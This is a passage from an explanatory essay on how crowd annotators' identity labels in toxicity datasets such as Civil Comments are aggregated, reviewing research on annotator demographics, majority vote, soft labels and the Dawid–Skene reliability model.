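| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
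| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Apart from threats, these differences are small. If the LGBTQ pool called 10 percent of comments identity attacks, a ratio of 0.905 would put the control pool at 9.1 percent. The confidence intervals, such as 0.939 to 0.976 for toxicity in the LGBTQ comparison, are probably too narrow. The regression has only three parameters beyond its baseline, too few for each annotator to have one, so it treats many answers from one person almost as if they came from many people.

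A small average difference between pools can hide larger differences in both directions. On about 12 percent of the comments, each specialized pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. One of these comments was "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control annotators rated it toxic, but none of the five LGBTQ annotators did.

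Chance accounts for part of the 12 percent. If half of a pool rates a comment "toxic" and half "not toxic", two random groups of five from that pool will differ by a full point 11 percent of the time. Most comments divide people less evenly, so some of the differences between the pools are probably real. Estimating how many would require comparing groups drawn from the same pool, but the published results compare only different pools.

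None of this measures whether people recognize a reference to a group. Everyone who read the sentence about gay family members could see whom it mentioned. The three pools disagreed only about whether it was toxic, and would probably have given it the same identity label.

The choice of comments also makes the study a poor test of recognition. Goyal and colleagues used models and the original crowd's identity labels to find comments about the two groups. A reference that both missed could enter only through the other 8,500 comments, which the researchers drew at random from those without the relevant labels. The gender dysphoria comment would have been eligible for that set. Missed references are therefore rare in the data, although an annotator's background should matter most for them.

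The researchers published every annotation, so someone could still search those 8,500 comments for missed references. If most of the LGBTQ pool saw an identity attack in a comment and no one in the control pool did, the comment might contain a reference that outsiders don't recognize. Five answers per pool are too few to settle any single case, but the search could produce a list of comments for well-informed readers to check.

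The three pools cover only two groups in one country and exclude everyone over 35. They also don't show how the original Civil Comments annotators compare with any of the three.

Older work suggests annotators' attitudes can matter more than their demographic categories. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, five of which were anti-Black. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate those five as racist (a correlation of −0.57), and conservatives were also less likely to (−0.44). Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5, on average), but the groups did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, the only associations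 Sap and colleagues report for anti-Black posts are with attitudes to racism, hate speech and free speech.

### Group averages and individual annotators

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found that those who had personally experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic, whatever their demographic group. LGBTQ+ people and young adults were also more likely to do so.

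Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used part of that survey to test whether demographic facts help to predict one person's answers. Their sample had 5,002 annotators, who had each rated about 22 comments on average. The researchers trained three kinds of model:

- The basic model had a separate output layer for each annotator, which learned from that person's own ratings.
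- The demographic model added a layer that all annotators in a group shared, for example all women.
- The control model had the same extra layers, but the researchers assigned annotators to groups at random.

Once a model had learned from a person's own ratings, adding their gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 for the basic model, 62.3 for the model given real demographic groups and 62.4 for the model given random ones.

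They connect this result with the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 annotators belong to a group, and that 60 percent of them know a certain coded term, compared with 8 percent of everyone else. Then 30 members and 76 outsiders know it. A member is seven and a half times as likely as an outsider to know the term, but most of the people who know it are outsiders. A user who treated every member's answer as expert and every outsider's as ignorant would be wrong about 20 members and 76 outsiders.

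The argument from missing information does not depend on that mistake, because it is about the whole pool of annotators. If half of the 1,000 annotators belonged to the group, 340 people would know the term instead of 106, and far more references would pass the threshold. Orlikowski and colleagues' result therefore doesn't refute the first premise. They compared their demographic model with one that already had data on how each person answered, and they note that group averages can still help to predict answers generally. They also used comments on all kinds of subjects, and would expect demographic facts to help more if the comments were about the groups in question.

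Studies that compare group averages are a more direct challenge. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) compared men's and women's answers on four tasks: rating the emotion in headlines, the similarity of words, sentiment, and how certain a writer is of a claim. They repeatedly shuffled the annotators between two groups to see how large a difference chance would produce. Only one of 11 comparisons was significant. On sentiment, men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women did.

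The word task is the closest of the four to recognizing an identity term, because it depends on what people associate with a word. Many of the word pairs came from associations typical of men, of women, or of people in India or the United States. Men and women still gave similar answers, although the difference in similarity ratings narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053). The headline data are much weaker evidence, because only three men and three women labeled them. There are only 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference. Biester and colleagues warn against generalizing to other tasks or to race and nationality, and note that the studies which did find differences mostly concern racism, hate speech and toxicity.

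More recent evidence also shows weak associations between annotators' demographics and their labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 34 US crowd workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 presidential election. They measured the associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The highest value was 0.27, between political ideology and labeling a post as speculation. For ideology and hate speech it was 0.17. Individual habits may explain much of even these associations. The tests cover about 3,000 sets of answers, but only three of the 34 annotators were Republicans, so one or two unusual people could produce a difference between parties.

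The studies support a weaker first premise than the usual one. Some kinds of experience change how people read some texts, but demographic categories are a rough guide to who has that experience. The studies asked about toxicity, sentiment and other judgments, so they did not measure how closely knowledge of coded identity terms follows those categories. Knowing the annotators' demographics would make a low share easier to interpret, but it would not show which of them could have recognized the reference.

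### What documentation would add and cost

Denton and colleagues, two of whom worked at Jigsaw, recommend that dataset developers publish summary statistics on their annotators and, where possible, each annotator's answers. They also advise following an established form of documentation, such as the *data statement*, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 as a standard description of a language dataset, including who labeled it. Jigsaw published the annotators' individual answers for Civil Comments but left out facts about the annotators that a data statement would have needed.

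Such documentation is unusual. Biester and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind 23 papers that introduced datasets. Of the 16 who replied, most had not collected annotators' demographics or had not considered it. Biester and colleagues do not treat this as simple neglect, because it is also good practice to collect only the personal information a project needs.

A demographic summary of the whole annotator pool would help with only part of the problem. Goyal and colleagues cite figures that put the US population at 4.5 percent LGBTQ and 13.4 percent African American. If the Civil Comments pool had matched those figures, 76 percent of comments with six randomly assigned annotators would have had no LGBTQ annotator, and 42 percent would have had no African American annotator. To identify these comments, a user would need demographic data linked to each annotator's code.

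Attaching demographic details to the annotations creates a risk of re-identification. In the sample that Orlikowski and colleagues used, 23 of 5,002 annotators identified as non-binary. At that rate, the 4,592 identity annotators of Civil Comments would include about 21 non-binary people. There would be fewer than three of them, on average, at each of eight education levels, and adding age or region would leave some of them alone in their category. Anyone who recognized such a person could then read several hundred of their judgments about religion, race and sexuality.

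Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, faced both this risk and non-response. They paid 524 crowd workers to rewrite demographic references in texts, for example by changing "women like shopping" to "men like shopping", and asked them to complete a voluntary survey about themselves. To protect the workers, the researchers hid the exact count for any category with 100 or fewer annotations. This is sensible, but it removes detail about the smallest groups, which are already the hardest to detect in a pool.

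People who skipped the gender question did 46.1 percent of the annotations. Women did at least 28.4 percent, but their share could be as high as 74.5 percent, depending on how many of the annotations with no stated gender were theirs. The researchers had put 163 reliable workers on a list for harder tasks, and these workers did about 70 percent of the annotations in the dataset. Of the annotations from this list, 60.7 percent came from people who had not stated their gender, compared with about 13 percent of the rest. Pay did not depend on answering, and the reasons for skipping the question are unknown. If people from stigmatized groups skip it more often, the published figures will make those groups look even smaller than they are.

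Goyal and colleagues reduced the risk by having the contractor recruit the annotators and keep their personal details. The researchers received only pseudonymous answers from each pool. Users can see which pool an answer came from without seeing a full profile of the person, but the researchers have to decide in advance which identities matter.

Instead of recording annotators' gender, ethnicity and age, developers could also test their knowledge, for example by asking them to explain a short list of coded terms. A person's score would reveal less about them than those details, although knowing a small community's slang can itself suggest membership. The score would also be more useful for interpreting a blank box, because a user could see whether the person who left it blank knew terms of that kind.

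## When a minority opinion is an error and when it is a loss

Even a complete record of which annotators know a coded term would explain only some minority opinions. People also give unusual answers because they read too quickly or understand the question differently from others. Suppose that two of ten annotators tick a label on each of these comments (the votes are invented).

| Comment | Label that two of ten tick | Why they tick it |
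|---|---|---|
| One about black paint | Black | They skim the text and notice only the word |
| One about "Mexicans" | Latino | They read the word as an ethnicity, and the others read it as a nationality |
| One about gender dysphoria | Transgender | They know what the term means, and the others don't |

All three labels have an annotator share of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects them all and a threshold of 0.2 accepts them all. Rejecting the first removes an error. Whether the second is right depends on what counts as a reference to an ethnicity, which the list of options does not define. Rejecting the third discards a correct answer that the other eight people did not know enough to give.

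Sometimes the outvoted annotators are the ones who leave a box blank. If most annotators have never heard of the television character Walter White, they may tick "white" on a comment about him, and the one person who watched the series won't. A lower threshold keeps more of the labels that most annotators overlook, but it also makes this kind of false label more common.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides disagreements about the safety of chatbot replies in a similar way. Some annotators misunderstand or mishandle the task, which calls for training and quality control. Some interpret an unclear instruction differently, which calls for clearer instructions. Others hold different values, which calls for a discussion about whose values should count. For identity labels, differences in knowledge matter more than differences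 in values, and the remedy is simpler. Developers can ask someone who knows the term or explain it to the annotators.

### A minority of annotators and a social minority

The two annotators who recognize "gender dysphoria" are a numerical minority whether they are transgender or nurses. A numerical minority is also a social minority when members of a social group answer differently from most other people and too few of them see the comment to reach the threshold. If every annotator belongs to the group, as in the LGBTQ pool that Goyal and colleagues recruited, the outvoted annotators do too.

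*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated annotations that contain both random errors and real disagreement between groups. It divided 150 artificial annotators into groups of 80 and 20 percent and gave each text five answers. When the groups disagree on a text, majority vote nearly always produces the larger group's answer, because five annotators drawn from this pool include three or more from the smaller group only 6 percent of the time. The paper's method estimates a separate answer for each group and how often each annotator answers at random. It recovered most of the smaller group's answers, and raising the rate of random answers from zero to a quarter lowered its accuracy for that group by only about 4 percent on average.

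The method requires data on each annotator's group and keeps both groups' answers. This suits questions on which two groups can reasonably differ, but not the question of whether a comment refers to transgender people, because if the groups disagree about that, one of them is wrong.

Evidence from real annotators is weaker than the simulation might suggest. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) calculated how well each annotator agreed with the aggregated labels in datasets on hate speech, emotion and sentiment. For "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had very low agreement. Careless annotators also get low scores, so the researchers tested whether agreement varied with the sentiment annotators' self-reported race, gender and politics.

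A one-way analysis of variance for each attribute tested whether group averages differed by more than chance would explain, and only race gave a significant result (*F*(2, 2387) = 3.77, *p* = 0.02). A follow-up Tukey test, which compares pairs of groups, found that white annotators agreed with the aggregated labels more than Black annotators did, with average kappas of 0.42 and 0.37 (*p* = 0.03). The averages for moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38) did not differ significantly, nor did those for men and women.

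The racial difference is small compared with the differences within each group, where the standard deviations are 0.26 and 0.27. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen white annotator agrees with the aggregated labels more than a randomly chosen Black annotator does about 55 percent of the time. The test's degrees of freedom imply 2,390 people, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, a discrepancy that is unexplained. With the same averages and spreads, 1,481 people would give a *p*-value of about 0.10, which is not significant by the usual standard. The result is modest evidence that majority vote favors white annotators' views of sentiment.

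### Disputed posts in HateXplain

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for signs that outvoted annotators had judged carefully. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each of which three crowd workers labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7 percent of the 15,383 training posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6 percent) divided the annotators only between hate speech and offensive. The researchers see the disagreement over these "boundary" posts as a dispute about where hate begins.

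On the other 57.4 percent of disputed posts, at least one annotator chose "normal", so most of the disputes were about whether the post was harmful at all. Muhumuza and colleagues also found that annotators disagreed on 67.9 percent of the posts with the final label "offensive", compared with 50.5 percent for hate speech and 35.5 percent for normal posts. However, "offensive" is the middle category and can lose votes to both of the others, so it would also be the most disputed if annotators occasionally chose a neighboring category by mistake.

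The words that annotators highlighted are better evidence. HateXplain records which words each person gave as the reason for a label. For two annotators with sets of highlighted words *A* and *B*, the researchers calculated the Jaccard similarity:

J(*A*, *B*) = number of words in both sets / number of words in either set.

Among pairs who chose different labels on boundary posts, 73.1 percent highlighted words with a similarity of at least 0.3, which the researchers count as substantial overlap, and 58.2 percent were above 0.5. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The 0.3 cutoff is low, since two people who each highlight four words and share two reach 0.33. But average similarity did not differ significantly between pairs who disagreed about the label (0.586) and pairs who agreed (0.568). People who had misread a post would probably have highlighted different words, so inattentive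 reading is unlikely to explain most of these disputes.

The overlap in what annotators highlight does not show whether they had different standards or different knowledge. Two people may highlight the same insult when only one knows it is a slur against a particular group. That person has a reason to choose "hate speech", while the other may see only rudeness.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third had a separate output layer, or head, for each of 106 annotators and averaged the heads' predictions.

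| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts labeled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

All three classifiers were about 69 percent accurate overall, which hides the gap in accuracy between agreed and disputed posts. The third had the widest gap but was much less confident in its mistakes. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training cannot recover what majority vote discards, and that developers have to change the annotation itself.

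Part of the drop in accuracy occurs because the study treats the majority label as correct. When annotators split two to one, only 67 percent of their own answers match that label. On disputed posts, the first classifier gave an outvoted annotator's answer 29.1 percent of the time, and more than two thirds of its "errors" there agreed with someone who had read the post. The classifiers predict majority labels poorly on disputed posts, but their low accuracy doesn't establish whether those labels were right.

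The researchers acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate different standards from noise, and that a two-to-one split could mean one person misread the post. HateXplain has no demographic data on its annotators, so the study cannot show that the outvoted people belonged to a social minority, although the study's title might suggest they did. The researchers also note that averaging the heads combines the individual answers again and may hide minority predictions the heads had learned.

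### Group judgments that majority vote removes

Oesterling and colleagues had both demographic data and far more annotators per text. They used DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. From each person's ratings, they learned a short list of rules, such as rating a conversation unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They compared these rules with those learned from experts' ratings.

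Some annotators rated a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Others objected to replies that avoided a harmful subject without refusing to discuss it, a case the safety policy did not clearly cover. The researchers call the first a failure to carry out the task and the second an ambiguity in the policy. A majority vote would discard both kinds of answer if most annotators disagreed with them.

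To study differences between groups, the researchers learned rules from the majority rating within each group and compared them with rules learned from the overall majority. Let *A* be 1 if most of a group rated a conversation unsafe, and *B* be 1 if most of all the annotators did. The number of the group's "unsafe" judgments that majority vote removes is

the number of conversations with *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.

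They also counted how many of these conversations each group's distinctive rules identified. Most demographic groups had rules that identified some. The rules explained fewer of the disagreements for Generation Z, college graduates, women and white people, who were the largest groups in their categories and had more influence on the overall result.

Some of the removed judgments could be due to chance, particularly in small groups. If 45 percent of all annotators consider a conversation unsafe, a randomly chosen group of 11 has a 37 percent chance of containing a majority who consider it unsafe. The count also leaves out conversations that a group considered safe and the overall majority did not, such as one with a word that the group has reclaimed.

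Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that a system also flags what those groups consider harmful. A similar rule for identity labels would accept a label if most annotators in any one group ticked it. This would recover knowledge concentrated in a small group, but each added group would be another source of false labels.

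*The Consensus Trap*, which draws on 346 papers, makes much broader claims. It calls majority vote "a primary site of demographic discrimination" and states that consensus typically defaults to "a Western, White, male perspective". Neither of the two studies it cites for the second claim fully supports it.

The first, *NLPositionality* (2023), examined two datasets and five models for judging hate speech and social acceptability. They most closely matched the judgments of Western, educated, white and young people. That supports "Western" and "white", but the study's discussion of its findings does not mention men. The study also does not show that majority vote caused the match, because the choice of annotators could have had the same effect.

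*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets a developer choose the makeup of a jury and then predicts how each juror would vote. According to *The Consensus Trap*, changing the jury altered 14 percent of toxicity classifications. This is evidence that results depend on who takes part, at least when votes are predicted, but not that an ordinary crowd votes like Western white men. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in how much they agreed with sentiment labels, so their results don't support calling the crowd's view male either.

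*The Consensus Trap* also argues that platforms treat annotators as interchangeable even when the annotators lack the context to understand coded language. This narrower claim is more relevant to identity labels because it concerns what annotators know rather than their opinions.

### Mentions as matters of fact

Most of this evidence is about toxicity, sentiment or safety, where people can disagree without either being wrong. Whether a comment mentions a group is closer to a matter of fact, so one could argue that the findings don't apply to identity labels and that an outvoted annotator has usually just made a mistake. How far this is right depends on why the annotator disagreed.

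A minority opinion is an error when it results from a slip. For example, an annotator who ticks "Black" on a comment about paint is wrong. Majority vote is a good way to remove such errors, as long as most annotators read the comment properly.

When annotators disagree because they read something differently, it matters whether the comment or the question is ambiguous. The writer of an ambiguous comment usually meant something specific, even if annotators can't tell what it was without seeing the rest of the discussion. But knowing more about the writer would not settle whether "Mexicans" should count as a reference to an ethnicity. Until someone defines the category, both answers are defensible, and applying a threshold to the votes hides that annotators were answering two different questions.

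Losing a minority opinion is more serious when the majority disagrees because it lacks knowledge. If eight of ten people don't find a joke offensive, they may have a different standard from the other two. But if eight of ten don't know that gender dysphoria concerns transgender people, they are mistaken, and majority vote turns their mistake into the label, which is a loss even if there is only one correct answer.

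The objection does hold for the numbers. A difference of 0.05 in agreement on sentiment does not measure how often Black annotators recognize references that white annotators miss. The disputes in HateXplain also provide no basis for estimating how many low shares in Civil Comments come from annotators who knew something the others didn't.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman et al., 2026) offers a way to check whether a task has one truth or several. Annotators judge whether each other's labels are valid, and a statistical model estimates where the differences in approval come from. If they come mainly from the texts, the task probably has one truth and some difficult cases. If they depend more on who gave the label and on which people approve of each other's answers, the annotators probably have different truths.

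This check could fail when only a few annotators know a coded term. They would approve of each other's ticks, and the rest would reject those ticks. The result would look like two groups with equally valid opinions, although only one group is right.

Whether errors vary more between texts or between annotators also depends on what counts as an error. Chew and colleagues analyzed 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. When they counted every departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between texts than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale). When they instead counted answers that annotators themselves later rejected, nearly all the measured variation was between annotators (1.19, compared with 0.05 between texts). The consensus standard counts a dissenting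 answer as an error whether the annotator was the only one who knew a term or clicked the wrong box.

### Tests that separate error from knowledge

Three further tests could help to explain why a few people ticked a label. The table shows the answers to expect.

| Cause of the ticks | The same people answer again later | The reasons they give | Members of the group answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Most leave the box blank | None, or one that doesn't fit the text | Most leave the box blank |
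| Different reading | Most tick it again | A definition, or one sense of a word | Often divided, like other people |
| Knowledge | Most tick it again | A fact that others can check | Many more tick it than among other people |

*Repeat questions* mainly identify slips. Under the binomial model, someone who ticked an unrelated comment by accident would tick it again 2 percent of the time, and someone who knew a coded term would tick it again 90 percent of the time. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues recommend measuring whether annotators agree with themselves over time. They found in a systematic review that researchers in language processing rarely report this.

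An annotator's answer can change even when the first one was not a slip. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) note in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* that human judgments are rarely consistent over time. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated with their own old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42, but with each other at 0.68, so they may have come to understand the task more similarly. Recognizing a term should be more stable than scoring subjectivity, unless the annotator learns the term between rounds.

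Users of the Civil Comments data can run a rough version of this test without new annotation by checking whether the same person ticked the same label on several comments containing one coded term. Someone who ticks "Transgender" on three comments about gender dysphoria is probably not doing so by mistake. If a term occurs in 300 of the 405,159 comments in the file of individual answers, and annotators received comments at random, about 300 of the 4,592 annotators would have seen it at least twice. That may be enough to show whether some people consistently recognize the term, but not to judge every comment.

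*Stated reasons* can show whether a label reflects knowledge or a different reading. The sentence data that Chew and colleagues analyzed come from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Four annotators explained each of their labels in one sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. *VariErr NLI* counts a label as an error if everyone who had given it then rejected their own explanation.

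By this standard, 188 of the 500 items (37.6 percent) had at least one wrong label. The rate is probably higher than for ordinary texts, because the items came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed. One rejected explanation, "the speaker does not understand", looks like a simple mistake, because the pair of sentences it was written for is about Jesuits in Asia and has no speaker. Annotators still stood by 88.6 percent of the explanations, and many items kept more than one valid label.

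People may also reject their own answer because someone else's explanation persuaded them. Such explanations would be useful for identity labels, because a tick alone gives annotators no reason to change their answers. If one annotator explained what gender dysphoria means, the eight who left the box blank could look the term up and reconsider.

Oesterling and colleagues warn that explanations are expensive to collect and that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The second problem is less serious here because other people can check whether the term means what the annotator wrote, even if the annotator ticked the box on a hunch and thought of the reason afterward.

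*Comparison with group members* shows whether the knowledge is more common within a group. In the earlier example, 60 percent of a group's members know a term but only 8 percent of other people do. With the binomial model's probabilities, about 12 of 20 members would tick the label, compared with about 5 of 20 outsiders. On an unrelated comment, fewer than one person in either pool would be likely to tick it. The outsiders are necessary because, without them, a high count among members might mean only that the reference is easy to recognize. The unrelated comments show whether members tick the label more often on everything.

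The pools can also differ because their annotators interpret the question differently. Latino annotators might be more likely than others to regard "Mexicans" as an ethnic term, even though everyone knows the word. If members say they ticked the label because of what a term means, others can check the claim in a dictionary or with other members. But if they say a nationality should count as an ethnicity, they disagree about what the question covers, and the people who wrote it have to decide.

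## Keeping each annotator's answer

Repeat questions and the other tests that separate slips from knowledge work only if a user can link each answer to the person who gave it. The annotator share removes that link. A disaggregated release keeps it by giving each person's answers to each comment a separate row. These six invented rows would produce the shares given earlier for the bicycle licensing comment:

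| Annotator | Black | Homosexual | Bisexual | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 102 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 103 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 104 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 105 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 106 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Share | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

To try another threshold on a single label, a user needs only the share of annotators who ticked it and the number of annotators. For a label that pools several others, the user needs each annotator's answers to count how many people ticked at least one of them. In this example, all six annotators ticked at least one of the labels pooled into "LGBTQ", so the pooled share is 1.00.

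The rows also let a user check one person's work and recount the votes without it. Suppose annotator 106 ticks "Transgender" on a third of all comments, whatever their subject. Without that person's vote, the share for "Transgender" is two out of five, and the comment no longer passes a threshold of one half.

Many users of Civil Comments never see individual annotators' answers. TensorFlow's version includes only the shares, not how many annotators answered. Jigsaw's file of individual answers covers only the training comments, so nobody can calculate exact pooled shares for the other 42,870 comments with identity labels, which include the standard test set.

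If researchers know annotators only by a code, they can see that people disagree but can't tell whether Annotator 106, for example, is transgender, a nurse or careless. Knowing more about the annotators lets researchers make more comparisons. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* could compare the answers of specialized pools with those of a control pool because each annotator's pool was known. Of the comments on which a specialized pool and the control pool strongly disagreed, 71 percent mentioned an identity, compared with about 50 percent of those on which they did not disagree. The disputed comments were also more often toxic, so their subject may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

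### Comparing annotators with the majority

To sort annotators into the six clusters described earlier, Marchiori Manerba and colleagues treated each person as a classifier and the aggregated toxicity label as the truth. For each identity, they calculated the three AUCs that Borkan and colleagues designed for classifiers, then averaged them into one score per annotator.

The analysis covered the 8,034 people who had rated at least 10 comments. It excluded the "other" identities and any identity for which 30 percent or more of the annotators had no score, which left 17 of the 24. The two largest clusters, with about 48 and 25 percent of the annotators, agreed well with the aggregated labels throughout.

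The researchers interpret a low score as a sign of bias. However, an annotator who understands a reclaimed word that most others take for an insult would also get a low score, because the method counts the majority as correct.

Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of the identity answers since. Klu and Sethi came closest, but they collected new answers to 337 difficult comments instead of using the released ones. An analysis could start with comments on which exactly one person ticked a label. An annotator's lone ticks are probably slips if they are scattered over unrelated subjects, but if they recur on comments that share a phrase, the phrase may be a coded term. Unlike a search for known terms, this could find terms the user has never heard of.

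### Soft labels

When Jigsaw released the individual answers, it suggested that weighting them by annotators' expertise or background could make models more accurate, VentureBeat reported. Researchers have since tried several ways of using individual answers, and their tests measure different things. *Accuracy* usually means agreement with the majority label. *Calibration* means how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, or how closely its probabilities match the split in annotators' answers. A test can also measure how well a model predicts *minority answers*, those that differ from the majority's. A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another.

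The simplest method is to train a classifier on soft labels. For text *i* and possible answer *c*, let *p*(*c*, *i*) be the proportion of annotators who gave that answer and *q*(*c*, *i*) the probability that the classifier assigns to it. Training then minimizes the loss

L = −Σᵢ Σ_c *p*(*c*, *i*) × log *q*(*c*, *i*).

For a yes-or-no identity label with annotator share *s*, each comment contributes

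−[*s* × log *q* + (1 − *s*) × log(1 − *q*)],

which is lowest when *q* equals *s*. The next table compares the losses for a comment that three of ten annotators ticked, using natural logarithms.

| Classifier's probability of "yes" | Loss with the hard label "no" | Loss with the soft label 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.64 |

Soft labels penalize a classifier for ruling the reference out, which hard labels reward. In the earlier model of a coded term, each annotator ticks the box with probability 0.27, but only 10 percent of the comments pass a threshold of one half. A classifier trained on hard labels will give comments containing the term a probability of about 0.10, compared with about 0.27 if it is trained on soft labels. The soft labels preserve more of the minority opinion, but a user who applies a cut-off of one half to the classifier's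 output will still get "no".

*Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) compared training on soft labels with training on majority labels, using two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on four tasks. The figures below are for RoBERTa, with the result for majority labels first and for soft labels second. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the annotators' answers, which is zero when the two match exactly.

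| Task | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) | Average confidence (%) | Distance from annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91.5 → 91.7 | 48.6 → 72.3 | 93.4 → 97.6 | 0.388 → 0.052 |
| Abusive language | 83.0 → 85.1 | 61.2 → 49.0 | 79.7 → 98.0 | 0.138 → 0.127 |
| Irony | 79.1 → 74.4 | 66.8 → 69.4 | 97.9 → 89.4 | 0.655 → 0.134 |
| Stance on a topic | 46.8 → 58.3 | 45.6 → 61.1 | 70.5 → 62.6 | 0.281 → 0.085 |

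The most consistent gain is in matching the spread of answers, which improved on every task with both models. Results are mixed for accuracy and for calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On stance, soft labels reduced RoBERTa's overconfidence from 24 points to 4, but on abusive language they turned slight underconfidence into overconfidence of 13 points.

The large gain in macro-F1 on hate speech is measured against weak baselines. After training on majority labels, BERT scored about 47.8, the same as a classifier that labels every post harmless, and RoBERTa did little better. Soft labels prevented this failure, but the comparison does not show how much they add to a classifier that already works. BERT's distance of 0.694 on the same posts is hard to explain. Its average confidence was 95 percent, and most annotators also considered most posts harmless,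 so its predictions should have been much closer to their answers.

The way researchers calculate soft labels also affects how well the labels preserve minority opinions. Muscato and colleagues convert the annotators' answers with the softmax function, which exponentiates numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, but do not make clear whether they apply it to vote counts. If they do, two votes against one become 0.73 and 0.27, close to the actual shares. With ten annotators, however, three ticks against seven blanks would become 0.018 and 0.982, and the minority opinion would almost disappear. Using the actual shares is safer for identity labels.

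In *Assessing Fairness in Machine Learning*, a master's thesis on hate speech in tweets, Van Raalte (2024) studied how soft labels affect different groups of annotators. Models trained on soft labels showed less bias against demographic groups on two fairness measures, although they were no more accurate overall. This is closer to evidence about minority answers, but it concerns group averages, and an outvoted person may belong to any group.

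### Scoring the annotators' reliability

Soft labels count every annotator equally. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that instead estimates how reliable each annotator is. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes it as an early alternative to majority voting, intended to recover the true label despite annotators' errors.

For an identity label, let π be the proportion of comments that refer to the group. Let *a*ⱼ be the probability that annotator *j* ticks a real reference and *b*ⱼ the probability that the same person ticks an unrelated comment. The calculation alternates between judging the comments and judging the people:

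1. Start with each comment's annotator share as a first estimate of *w*, the probability that the comment refers to the group.
2. Estimate π, *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, counting each comment as a reference to the extent of its *w*.
3. Use these estimates to calculate a new *w* for each comment:

   *w* = π*R* / [π*R* + (1 − π)*N*].

*R* is the probability of the ticks and blanks if the comment refers to the group. It is the product of *a*ⱼ for each annotator who ticked the label and 1 − *a*ⱼ for each who did not. *N* is the probability if the comment does not refer to the group, and is the same product with *b*ⱼ in place of *a*ⱼ.
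4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Suppose five people, A to E, label the same 100 comments, and only E knows a certain coded term.

| Comments | Number | Who ticks the label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain references | 10 | All five |
| Coded references | 10 | Only E |
| Unrelated | 80 | Nobody |

The coded comments start with *w* = 0.2. From this, the model estimates that A to D catch 83 percent of references and that E ticks 9 percent of unrelated comments. The next value of *w* for the coded comments is

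0.12 × (1/6)⁴ / [0.12 × (1/6)⁴ + 0.88 × 0.09] ≈ 0.001.

The calculation soon converges on the majority's labels. It gives E a false-tick rate of 11 percent and the others an error rate of zero, when in fact E made no mistakes and the others missed half of the references.

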